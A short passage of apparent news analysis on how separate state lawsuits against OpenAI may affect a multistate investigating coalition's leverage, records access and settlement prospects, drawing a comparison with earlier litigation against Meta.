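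The coalition faces risks too. OpenAI's lawyers may be slower to give New York sensitive records if they fear the records will reach states already suing the company. The company may also offer the coalition less money if it expects to pay 11 other states separately. If OpenAI wins an early case, it will be more confident about refusing to settle.

The lawsuits probably strengthen the states that are still investigating. Separate suits against Meta did not prevent a joint settlement, which Meta signed only once it was on trial. OpenAI doesn't face that pressure yet, because no state has brought it to trial.
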